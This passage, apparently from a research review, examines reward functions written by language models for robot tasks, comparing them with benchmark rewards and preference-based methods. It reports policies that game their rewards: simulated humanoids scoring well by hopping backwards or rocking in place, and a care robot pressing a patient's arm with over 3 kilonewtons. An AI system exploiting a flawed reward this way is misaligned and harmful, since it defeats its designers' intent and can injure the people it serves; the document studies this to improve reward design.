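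Rewards from a single round can differ greatly. In one run, in which a robot arm had to press a button, the best of the first eight rewards led to success in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly retune the coefficients.

They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never saw. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, random rewards had a distance of about 0.65, and rewards from three of the four methods tested had a distance of about 0.2. The average distance rose slightly over five rounds, so the retuning improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's.

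Policies that scored well sometimes behaved badly. In tasks where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned a similar reward. The benchmark's reward is therefore at fault, not just the training. In another task, a care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

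The study had only two raters, both of them co-authors. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether a policy had completed its task but at only 0.54 on whether it looked natural. This disagreement hardly affects the result for the humanoids, which received the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings. Unnatural success was less common overall. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 75 clips that the raters judged largely successful looked clearly unnatural.

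Giving a language model the exact trade-offs does not guarantee a better reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a model a description stating, for example, that one more percentage point of the population in a critical condition was as bad as the strictest lockdown. The rewards it wrote had an average alignment score of −0.14, no better than the −0.08 without the description. When a model used the same description to answer preference questions, the weights fitted to its answers scored 0.32. For one of the insulin rewards, writing the reward directly scored 0.21 and answering questions scored 0.84. Direct writing works well when the goal is simple, and it scored 1.00 on a traffic task whose true reward is just the average speed.

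### Faults that need another term

To find out whether better weights could fix a fault, a designer can write each preference as an inequality and look for weights that satisfy them all. If such weights exist, the weights may be the only problem. This is probably true of many of the driving rewards, because a large enough crash penalty ranks crashing below parking and still ranks a successful drive highest. If no such weights exist, the reward lacks a term, measures something wrongly, or has to express a goal that no weighted sum can. No exchange rate works for the delivery robot, because it would have to be above 0.2 to rank arrival above staying and below 0.2 to rank staying above a breakdown.

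The hopping humanoid also suggests that the reward is missing a term. The benchmark's walking reward combines upright posture, speed and low effort, and hopping backwards can score well on all three. To reliably separate hopping from walking, the reward would also have to measure the gait or the direction the body faces, whatever the weights. Language models are likely to omit such terms because, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes, task descriptions usually state what to achieve but leave out much of how to achieve it.

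The care robot is harder to classify. The benchmark's reward for it already includes contact force, so the weight on excessive force may have been too low. But the reward is summed over a run of 1,000 steps, so many good steps can make up for one terrible one. A hard constraint on force would protect the patient more reliably than a larger weight.

Asking people to compare imaginary outcomes cannot reveal a missing term if the outcomes are described using only the terms already in the reward, as they are in Shi and Knox and in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. An operator choosing between "10 kilojoules and 50 metres short" and "no energy and 100 metres short" has no reason to think of a broken-down robot blocking the road. Someone ranking videos of real runs would see the breakdown, and the alignment score would then stay below 1 whatever the weights.

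Videos do not show how hard a robot is pressing, so a designer who needs to know has to take the force from the simulator. In the BIRD study, raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 for care tasks, where success depends on contact and force.
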